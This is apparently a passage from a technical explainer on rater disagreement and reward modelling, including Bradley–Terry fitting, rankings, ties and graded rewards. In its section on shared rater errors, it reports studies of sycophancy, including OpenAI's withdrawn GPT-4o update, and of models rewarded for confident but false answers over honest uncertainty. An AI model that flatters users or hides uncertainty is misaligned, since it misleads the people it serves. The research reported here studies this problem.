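In the last mixture, extra votes don't help, because raters never err on the easy pairs and the other pairs have no right answer. The observed improvement from 72% to 77% suggests that the real data are closer to the first two rows. However, the agreement rates have margins of error of a few points, which are too wide to choose between these rows. If judges err independently, the accuracy of a perfect predictor must be between 72% and 83%.

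### The same rater, asked twice

Agreement between raters can't show whether a rater would make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this in a study of chatbots that remember their users. The researchers took questions that participants had asked ChatGPT and generated two new replies to each, only one of which could draw on personal details about the participant. Participants rated which reply they would rather receive on a five-point scale, from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

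Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%:

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The formula for two judges also works for one person judging twice. A rate of 68% means a person picks their usual choice about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These people were judging replies to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the questioner wanted. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of such replies, but even users seem to change their minds often. Some may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

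Slight preferences were barely more consistent than guessing. Coin flips would match 17 or more of the 29 earlier answers nearly a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. But with so few cases, the difference in consistency between slight and strong preferences is uncertain, and ten people are too few to show how consistent raters are in general. The pairs were also unusual, because both replies came from the same model and because whether a chatbot should bring up your personal life depends partly on mood.

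For summaries, the agreement rate between raters gives a rough lower limit on test-retest consistency. Two people can disagree because they want different things or understand the task differently, and these differences usually don't arise when one person answers twice. If raters agree with each other 72% of the time, they should on average agree with themselves at least as often.

### Four causes of disagreement

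The flea-control summaries described earlier show how people can disagree for different reasons. Summary A keeps the poster's worry about harming the dogs but makes a false claim about Comfortis, while summary B leaves the worry out.

A rater who skims the post may miss the false claim and pick A by mistake. The same rater would probably correct this on a second reading. Two raters may also understand the criteria differently. If one thinks the "essence" of the post is the worry about the dogs, and the other thinks it is the wish for a lasting treatment, they will disagree however carefully they read.

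Raters who understand the criteria the same way can still have different values. One may think a false statement is always worse than an omission, while another may care more about the dogs' safety. Finally, a rater may find both summaries adequate and have no settled preference. Because the form still requires an answer, they pick one, but they might choose differently on another day.

| Cause | Would the rater choose the same output again? | Would discussion settle it? | What would help |
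|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often not | Yes | More votes, or more time per pair |
| Different reading of the criteria | Yes | Yes, once raters agree what the words mean | Clearer instructions |
| Different values | Yes | Rarely | Recording who prefers what |
| No settled preference | Often not | Only by creating a preference | A tie option, or a better question |

An agreement rate reflects all four sources of disagreement combined. The 95% agreement among researchers who had discussed their pairs suggests that slips and different readings caused much of the disagreement about summaries, since discussion can fix both. But these researchers worked together on one project and had written the criteria themselves. People with less in common might have kept disagreeing, and people who are unsure may defer to a colleague.

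Raters may disagree because they read the criteria differently or because they have different values, and the remedy depends on which is the case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If so, the raters are answering different questions, and the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they understand the question alike but want different things, rewriting the instructions won't help, and a single score has to favour some raters over others. Asking the same rater twice can't distinguish the two cases because the rater would be consistent in both. A researcher would have to ask raters how they understood the criteria, or look for groups of raters who differ in the same way across many questions.

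### Whether raters have a preference to report

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine raters' answers without checking whether the answers are preferences at all. They draw on decades of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people asked the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several political issues. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other experiments, people sometimes chose option A over option B but gave B the higher score when asked to rate each.

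Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, still carries some information. For example, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. But training on a non-attitude only adds noise or teaches the model about the wording of the question.

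They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Their argument is mainly about value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. To support it, they analysed two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were.

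#### Scores for similar prompts

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave on near-identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, about 20%. A check in their appendix, using a much larger pool of pairs and the same similarity threshold, gives about 55%. Neither figure measures how often people changed their minds. Only 65 of the 136 cases involved identical replies, and a person should score different replies differently if one is better.

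They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person said "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems with the measurement, such as the person not reading the reply, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

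These cases show that repeated scores can differ enormously, but they are weaker evidence about why. The researchers did the classifying themselves, and one of their tests for a non-attitude was whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. Eighteen of the 25 non-attitudes were about greetings, thanks and similar stock phrases. Arbitrary scores for a reply like "Hi there!" aren't surprising, and a developer could leave such exchanges out of the training data. The analysis also started from inconsistent scores, so it can't show how often people scored the same reply consistently.

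#### Scores for reworded requests

The PluriHarms analysis tested whether wording changed people's scores, using three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

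The result depended heavily on the pair. Only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor requests. On average, people scored one version of the reactor request 15 points higher than the other. The wording alone could have caused this, or people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't, since one version was about ignoring alarms and the other was about maximising power. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

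#### Verdicts that changed when raters were removed

The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If this is right, the choice of raters would matter a great deal for safety training. But "inconsistent" means something different here than in the earlier analyses.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected for random sets of that rater's scores:

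inconsistency = (variance within the theme) ÷ (expected variance in random sets of the same size)

A low value means that the rater scored requests within a theme more alike than requests in general, which could be a sign of a stable attitude to the theme. But suppose one rater scores every request about weapons 95, and another scores them from 40 to 95 depending on how specific they are. If their other scores are similar, the second rater will look less consistent, even though neither has scored the same request twice and the second may only be reading more closely.

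The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a verdict of harmful. According to the appendix, drawing panels from only the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, reversed the verdict on 17 requests. Drawing from only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers didn't test a randomly chosen half, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed just from halving the pool.

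The more consistent raters also scored requests about 13 points higher for harm on average than the less consistent raters. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two averages should have been similar. This is good evidence that the choice of raters can shift a harm verdict in one direction, but weaker evidence that the stricter verdicts are the real preferences, because people who draw finer distinctions may find fewer requests harmful.

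Scores out of 100 are also likely to be less stable than comparisons, for the reasons that led Ziegler and colleagues to give up on scores. A person may score a reply 70 the first time and 55 the second, but prefer it to the alternative both times. Participants in the memory study compared two replies, which is closer to reward-model training, and they still changed their answers in about a third of cases. So Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers should measure consistency, but their data don't show what share of ordinary comparisons are non-attitudes.

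Measuring each rater's consistency would be fairly cheap. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgement, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. That gives 100 repeats per rater, enough to estimate each rater's consistency to within about 10 percentage points. With only 15 to 20 repeats, which they say would be enough, a rater whose true rate is 70% could easily score 50% or 90%.

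### Whether to remove the disagreement

Removing doubtful labels didn't improve Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, though it should help if many labels are noise. This was true whether they left out low-confidence choices or the raters with the poorest agreement. They set the confidence threshold separately for each rater, so that choices above it would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average.

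An unreliable label can still be useful. Suppose raters pick the better summary 60% of the time when they are unsure. Across 1,000 such pairs, about 600 labels are right and 400 are wrong, and a model trained on all of them can learn from the difference. If the labels were pure non-attitudes, removing them should have done no harm. The harm it did suggests that even low-confidence choices about summaries usually had some preference behind them.

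Gooding and Mansoor filtered by pair instead of by rater or confidence. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from comparisons that several people had judged. The first set had the pairs with the highest agreement, the second had those with the lowest, the third had a range of agreement like that of the original data, and the fourth was random. The reward model trained on the third set was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

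Gooding and Mansoor argue that raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, for instance because it is ungrammatical, and that a model learns little from such pairs, whereas harder pairs can teach it about tone or concision. They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model trained on high-agreement pairs matched the experts better on factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35), while the model trained on pairs with a range of agreement matched them better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). A developer who keeps only the pairs that everyone agrees on may therefore change what the reward model measures.

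Contrary to Stiennon and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs from public datasets barely improved their reward models, while adding filtered pairs improved them steadily. Adding back the pairs that had failed the filtering checks, with their labels reversed, helped further.

The difference probably comes from the data. Liu and colleagues collected pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs included text written by language models. Much of this kind of data also has machine-made labels. Stiennon and colleagues had trained and supervised their raters, so they had fewer bad labels to remove. The filtering method also mattered. In a test on one round of data, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Neither project removed raters for contradicting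 themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

### Errors that raters share

The calculation with q assumes that judges err independently. If they tend to make the same error, agreement goes up and extra votes make the result worse. Suppose 70% of raters would choose a confident but false answer over a hesitant and correct one. A single rater picks the false answer 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of nine 90%. The raters who preferred copied sentences in 2019 made this kind of error, as did the crowdworkers who liked replies with broken links. Raters may also share a preference for longer text.

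#### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the faults that crowdworkers marked in the answers, including factual errors, with those marked by experts. Crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. In a separate analysis, factual accuracy had too little influence on overall preference scores.

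This error is hard to correct by adding a separate question about accuracy to the form, because style also affected the crowdworkers' judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in data that developers use for training, where raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to penalise "I'm not sure", even when it is the honest answer.

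#### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied replies that tell users what they want to hear. They used a language model to describe how the two replies in each of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons differed, for example in accuracy, tone, or agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which reply the crowdworkers chose.

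The crowdworkers in that dataset were also the users, so they were choosing between replies to their own opinions. Some of the effect could be legitimate, since a reply that matches a true belief is also correct. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception, to separate truth from flattery. They compared replies that corrected the user with well-written replies that agreed. People usually preferred the correction but sometimes chose the agreeable reply, and they had more trouble telling the two apart when the misconception was more difficult.

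Later studies found the same preference outside factual questions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side as higher in quality, and trusted the chatbot more. That year, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings came from a very large number of users, but collecting more ratings doesn't remove a preference that most users share.

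#### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement between language models used as judges can be misleading. On the 300 Chinese pairs, Jin and colleagues found that six language models agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time, much more than the three students did. But the models agreed with individual students only 74% to 90% of the time. The models' high agreement with one another doesn't necessarily mean that their labels are more reliable than the students'. Developers train the models on similar text, so they may have similar habits.

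Finding a shared error requires something from outside the group, such as a fact, an expert or a careful second look at the source. Liu and colleagues measured how much this can help when annotators filter pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good reply to each request needed, and by 3.2 when they also followed the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models and required them to check factual claims. The three tests used different sets of pairs, which could account for a difference of up to 0.6 points, so the notes may have helped little. The improvement from checking is too large for this to explain.

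## Turning comparisons into a single score

Training requires a score for every output, but raters only choose between pairs of outputs. The Bradley–Terry model relates these choices to scores by assuming that each output has a fixed worth, which raters perceive with some random error.

### From hidden worth to a probability

On this account, a rater who looks at an output s for prompt p perceives its worth imperfectly:

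perceived worth = R(s; p) + error

The rater picks whichever output seems better. They pick the one with the lower R only if errors in their judgment are large enough to reverse the true gap in R, and how often this happens depends on how the errors are distributed.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every output. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time of the kind that describes radioactive decay. So the output that seems best is the one with the shortest wait, and an output of worth R behaves like an atom that decays at the rate exp(R). The chance that one atom decays before another is its share of their combined rate:

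P(s1 preferred to s2) = exp(R(s1; p)) ÷ [exp(R(s1; p)) + exp(R(s2; p))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(s1; p)) leaves only the difference between the two scores:

P(s1 preferred to s2) = σ(R(s1; p) − R(s2; p)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−t))

The logistic function, σ, turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the log odds of the choice, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). Chess federations rate players with the same formula on a different scale.

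According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has one true worth, that each rater sees it through a personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two outputs being compared follows a logistic distribution. If that difference followed a normal distribution instead, the model would be the one Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The two curves are very similar, and the logistic one is easier to work with.

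The formula doesn't depend on where the randomness comes from. The gap is the same whether 73% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or every rater chooses A 73% of the time. The probability q that a rater makes the majority choice now depends on the gap, whereas the earlier calculation of agreement rates used the same q for every pair. Raters therefore nearly always agree when the gap is large, and agree half the time when it is zero.

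### Fitting the scores to the choices

Nobody can observe R, so developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices:

σ(gap in comparison 1) × σ(gap in comparison 2) × …

Each gap is the reward model's score for the preferred output minus its score for the rejected one. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, so developers take its logarithm, which turns it into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. Each comparison then contributes a loss of

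−ln σ(r_θ(preferred; p) − r_θ(rejected; p))

This loss is the same −ln q as in supervised fine-tuning, but q is now the probability of a rater's choice instead of the probability of a word.

Training repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so each comparison pushes the preferred output's score up, and the rejected output's score down, with a force of 1 − σ(gap). That is the probability the model had given to the opposite choice:

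| Preferred output's lead | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change it, and it learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or can't separate. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which limits the damage from a mistaken label. The gradient also never reaches zero, so if every label for a pair favors the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and no finite gap minimizes it.

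Most outputs in a reward model's training set appear in only one comparison. The set typically has N outputs and N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each output. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that used Bradley–Terry scores to rank 130 chatbots. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average.

The reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from the text, so that similar outputs get similar scores. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one summary that keeps the poster's question and one that leaves it out, and raters prefer the first kind in 730 of them. Training on those 730 labels widens the score gap between the two kinds, and training on the other 270 narrows it. The two effects balance when the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the summary with the question, which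 corresponds to a gap of 0.99. The network can therefore learn a moderate gap even though nobody judged the same pair twice. If it memorised individual pairs instead, nothing would limit the gaps.

### When no scores fit

Suppose that many raters judge each pair of three outputs, A, B and C, for one prompt. If A beats B 73% of the time, A's score is 0.99 higher than B's. If B beats C 60% of the time, B's score is 0.41 higher than C's. A's score must then be 0.99 + 0.41 = 1.40 higher than C's, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time.

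With these scores, a comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model predicts that 27% of raters will do so. Even the best scores leave an average loss of 0.58 on this pair, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 guess.

Now suppose that people choose A over C only 65% of the time. That is a gap of 0.62, and no set of three scores can produce gaps of 0.99, 0.41 and 0.62. This can happen even when most raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, because some pairs are easier to judge than others. A and B may be the same summary except that B gets the poster's age wrong, which raters easily notice. C may be written quite differently, so a rater comparing it with A has to weigh several differences at once and chooses less reliably. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this difference in difficulty, because it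 assumes that errors have the same spread for every output.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fitting procedure returns in such cases. It finds the scores with predictions closest to the real choice rates, where "closest" means the smallest average KL divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). The average gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often in the data. The fitted scores for the example therefore depend on how many raters see each pair:

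| Pair | Raters' actual choices | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with ten times as many A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 67% | 64% |
| B over C | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| A over C | 65% | 71% | 66% |

In the last column, B and C have almost the same score, although raters' opinions of them haven't changed. The developer's choice of which outputs to pair therefore partly determines the scores. This problem disappears when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, and extra comparisons then only make the estimates more precise.

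Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of dataset that always fits. If the preferred outputs come from one source and the rejected outputs independently from another, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the score

R(s; p) = ln(probability that the first source writes s ÷ probability that the second source writes s)

Developers can create comparisons by having a strong language model write all the "good" outputs and a weak one write all the "bad" outputs. If the strong model writes a particular answer four times as often as the weak one, the answer's score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Even if the scores fit the comparisons well, they reflect which model probably wrote an answer rather than its quality, so a harmless habit of the strong model, such as a favourite opening phrase, would also raise the score.

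### What the scores leave undetermined

#### The zero point for each prompt

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all outputs for a prompt does not change it. Scores of 2 and 1 for two summaries fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. The number added can differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that such shifts leave the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of outputs within each prompt unchanged.

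The training method therefore doesn't guarantee that scores for different prompts are comparable. A trained network does set a zero point for each prompt, but this is a by-product of how it computes scores, and no comparison in the data tests it. The zero point doesn't affect which of several answers to one question scores highest, but it matters if a developer scores answers to 10,000 different questions and keeps the top 1,000, because some questions may get high scores whatever the answer. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also relies on the fact that anything depending only on the prompt cancels out.

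A network trained to predict ratings, unlike one trained on comparisons, has to get the level of its scores right as well as the gaps between them. If people rate two answers to a question 7 and 8 out of 10, and the model predicts 2 and 3, the gap is right but the squared error is still 25 on each answer. *Poolwise* makes this contrast between the two kinds of loss. Ziegler and colleagues found problems with ratings, but ratings contain information about level that comparisons lack.

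Raters could also compare answers to different questions, which would give the scores for those questions a common zero point. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason, which is that raters choose least reliably between similar answers. Answers to different questions differ more on average, so they should be easier to judge. In simulations that used existing reward models as raters, these comparisons produced better reward models, mainly when the answers to each question were very alike. They helped little when the same-question comparisons already paired the best and worst of ten answers.

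This probably wouldn't work as well with people. A human rater would have to decide whether a fairly good poem is better than a very good explanation of a tax form, which can be hard even though the two differ a lot. The simulated raters only had to compare two numbers. And if those raters were trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the differences between their scores for different prompts were partly arbitrary.

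#### The scale

Multiplying the scores changes the fit. For example, doubling a gap of 0.99 raises the predicted choice rate from 73% to 88%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because only differences matter, but that only means that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The data determine the size of the gaps, though it is hard to know what that size means.

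If raters' errors have a spread of b, the probability that they prefer s1 is

σ((worth of s1 − worth of s2) ÷ b)

The reward model learns an output's worth divided by b, which is larger when raters choose less consistently, and it cannot separate the two. Suppose two outputs differ in worth by 2. Careful raters with b = 1 choose the better one 88% of the time, and hurried raters with b = 2 choose it 73% of the time. A model trained on the first group's choices learns a gap of 2, and a model trained on the second group's learns a gap of 1. A large gap can mean that one output is much better, or that the difference is small but obvious, like a spelling mistake in an otherwise identical text.

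Sun and colleagues calculated how rater skill and variation in the quality of a model's answers jointly affect the share of correct labels. They assumed that the quality of answers to a prompt is normally distributed and represented rater skill by β, the inverse of b. The share of correct labels then depends only on β multiplied by the standard deviation of answer quality. Raters pick the better answer 67% of the time when this product is 1 and 78% of the time when it is 2. Doubling rater skill therefore improves the labels as much as doubling the standard deviation.

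Very large gaps are also hard to measure. A choice rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Telling these apart would take thousands of comparisons of similar pairs, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference. Sun and colleagues' analysis therefore favours comparing outputs that are fairly close in worth. This is in tension with their advice to use more varied pairs, since close pairs produce more wrong labels.

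#### Whether the output is any good

Since comparisons don't record whether either output is good, a high score means only that people would probably prefer the output to others for the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a score above which a developer could trust an answer.

After training, Stiennon and colleagues normalised the reward model's outputs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of 0, and a positive score meant better than that average. This makes the scores easier to read, but it shifts them all by the same amount, so the zero point can still differ from post to post. The human summary of one post may have a score of 2 and that of another −2. If the reward model's predictions are right, a model's summary with a score of 1 would lose to the human summary 73% of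 the time on the first post and beat it 95% of the time on the second. The meaning of zero also depends on how good the human-written summaries are.

### Rankings

When raters rank several outputs, the simplest approach is to split each ranking into pairs and apply the ordinary loss to each pair. In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through shuffled pairs trains the model on the same text eight times, which leads to overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by keeping each prompt's pairs together and averaging their losses. Lambert explains that averaging also keeps prompts with long rankings from having too much influence on training. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

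Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent choices, which they aren't. With the scores from the earlier example (A ahead of B by 0.99 and B ahead of C by 0.41), three independent choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 17% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the pairwise loss assigns some probability to impossible results.

The Plackett–Luce model fits the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the rater picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each pick is that output's share of the total exp(R). In the example, exp(R) is 4.06 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, so

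P(A, then B, then C) = 4.06/6.56 × 1.5/2.5 ≈ 0.37

With two outputs, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, notes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings and splitting the rankings into pairs both find the right scores with enough data, if the true reward is a linear function of known features. With large samples, the Plackett–Luce fit is more precise. The proof assumes that people rank outputs as the model describes. A rater who picks out the worst output first and works upwards would produce rankings with different probabilities, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

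### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives no probability to a tie. OpenAI dropped tied pairs when it trained InstructGPT's reward model, although a tie is good evidence that two outputs are close in worth. How a developer handles ties can change the scores considerably. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 40 call it a tie:

| Treatment of ties | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
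| Drop them | 0.69 |
| Make undecided raters choose, and assume they choose at random | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.49 |
| Davidson model | 0.69 |

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the last two, which extend the Bradley–Terry model. Each adds a parameter that controls how common ties are. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a rater reports a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold α. A therefore wins with probability σ(gap − α), B wins with probability σ(−gap − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

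The Davidson model, from 1970, requires the odds of A beating B to depend only on their worths, not on the number of ties. Here the odds are 40 to 20, so the score gap is ln 2, or 0.69, the same as when the developer drops the ties. In training, however, each tied pair pulls the scores of its outputs together under the Davidson model, because ties are most likely when the scores are equal, while a dropped pair has no effect. This difference matters when most pairs have only one label, since a tie may be all the developer knows about a pair.

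*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias that arises when people sometimes see no difference between two texts but developers fit a model that doesn't allow ties. In the table, forcing a choice makes A's lead look smaller than under either of the models that allow ties. The paper suggests that human-labelled datasets that include ties could significantly improve preference modelling.

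### Strong preferences and grades

The ordinary loss also ignores how strongly a rater preferred the winner. One remedy is to require a larger gap for stronger preferences by subtracting a margin m:

−ln σ(r_θ(preferred; p) − r_θ(rejected; p) − m)

If the preferred output leads by 1, the ordinary push is 0.27. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.50, the same push that equal scores get without a margin. But score gaps then no longer correspond to choice rates. If every label has a margin of 1, a pair on which raters split 73 to 27 settles at a gap of about 1.64, which means an 84 to 16 split under the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin should also depend on how much better the preferred output is, not on how sure the rater is. Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point scale recorded confidence, so using it to set margins would give large gaps to small but obvious differences.

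*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that is given a prompt and an output, and the grade probabilities are those it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. The probability that one output is preferred to another is the probability that a grade drawn from the first output's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. The researchers average the grades, weighted by their probabilities, to get a single reward.

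An output that gets a 2 or an 8 with equal probability has the same average score as one that always gets a 5, but the first distribution shows that the model is unsure or that raters might disagree. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every output's score has a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. Letting the spread vary between outputs allows the model to represent that some are harder to judge, as output C was in the earlier example.

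Comparisons alone don't make the grades absolute judgements, even though they look like them. The training objective pushes the preferred output's grade towards 9 and the rejected output's grade towards 1, even if both outputs are excellent. The grades stay roughly sensible because the language model had already learned what a 3 or an 8 out of 9 means. To anchor the grades properly, the researchers labelled outputs as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to grade them within 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

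The test used 100 answers that experts had picked as good and 100 they had picked as bad. Without the extra labels, the model generally graded good answers above 5 and bad ones below 5. With the labels, most good answers got 7 to 9 and most bad ones 1 to 3. This improves on a Bradley–Terry score, but the gain came more from the extra labels, which were a new kind of human judgement, than from the new formula.

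The formula itself made a modest difference to accuracy. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead, its benchmark results were 1.1% to 2.1% worse. They also compared several methods on role-play conversations, using a smaller model and a test set of 500 questions. The figures show how often each method ranked a pair correctly:

| Method | Trained on role-play data | Trained on role-play and general data |
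|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Grades | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Grades with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

A margin helped about as much as the grades did, and more when the training data were mixed. Quality labels helped in both cases, but on general benchmarks they raised some results and lowered others. The researchers blame this on the general labels, which an AI system had produced and people had only lightly corrected.

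### Whether only the order matters

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who draws 500 answers and keeps the best can use any reward model that ranks them correctly, even if the gaps between its scores don't match raters' choice rates. Predicting those rates accurately may also be harder than getting the order right.

One proposed alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single output, whether that output won or lost its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning serve as the score. Any standard classification method will work, including those based on decision trees, which don't fit easily into the paired structure that the Bradley–Terry loss requires.

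The classifier does set a zero point for each prompt, but that zero point isn't useful. If each prompt has one winner and one loser, the loss is lowest when the winner's score is as far above 0 as the loser's is below it. The scores of an excellent pair and a terrible pair would therefore both centre on 0.

The researchers compared classifiers with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models stood in for human raters, with errors added to between 5% and 38% of their choices. The researchers then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored that answer with the existing model that had stood in for the raters. The classifiers generally did better, and their results fell less as errors became more common, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10%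 of the labels were wrong.

By the earlier estimate, about one label in six in Stiennon and colleagues' data differs from the majority choice, an error rate that would favour the classifier. But the simulated raters in the experiment made errors at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The Bradley–Terry loss can therefore do worse than the classifier even when its assumptions are true, perhaps because noisy labels make exact choice rates hard to learn. The experiment doesn't show how well either method works when raters share errors, such as favouring confident answers.

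The argument that only the order of scores matters also doesn't apply to every use of the score. Sun and colleagues make it for methods that select among finished outputs. Reinforcement learning raises the average score, which depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one policy always writes an answer that scores 1, while another writes answers that score 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. If a different reward model scores the best answer 3 instead of 1.8, the order of the three answers is the same, but the second policy now has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.

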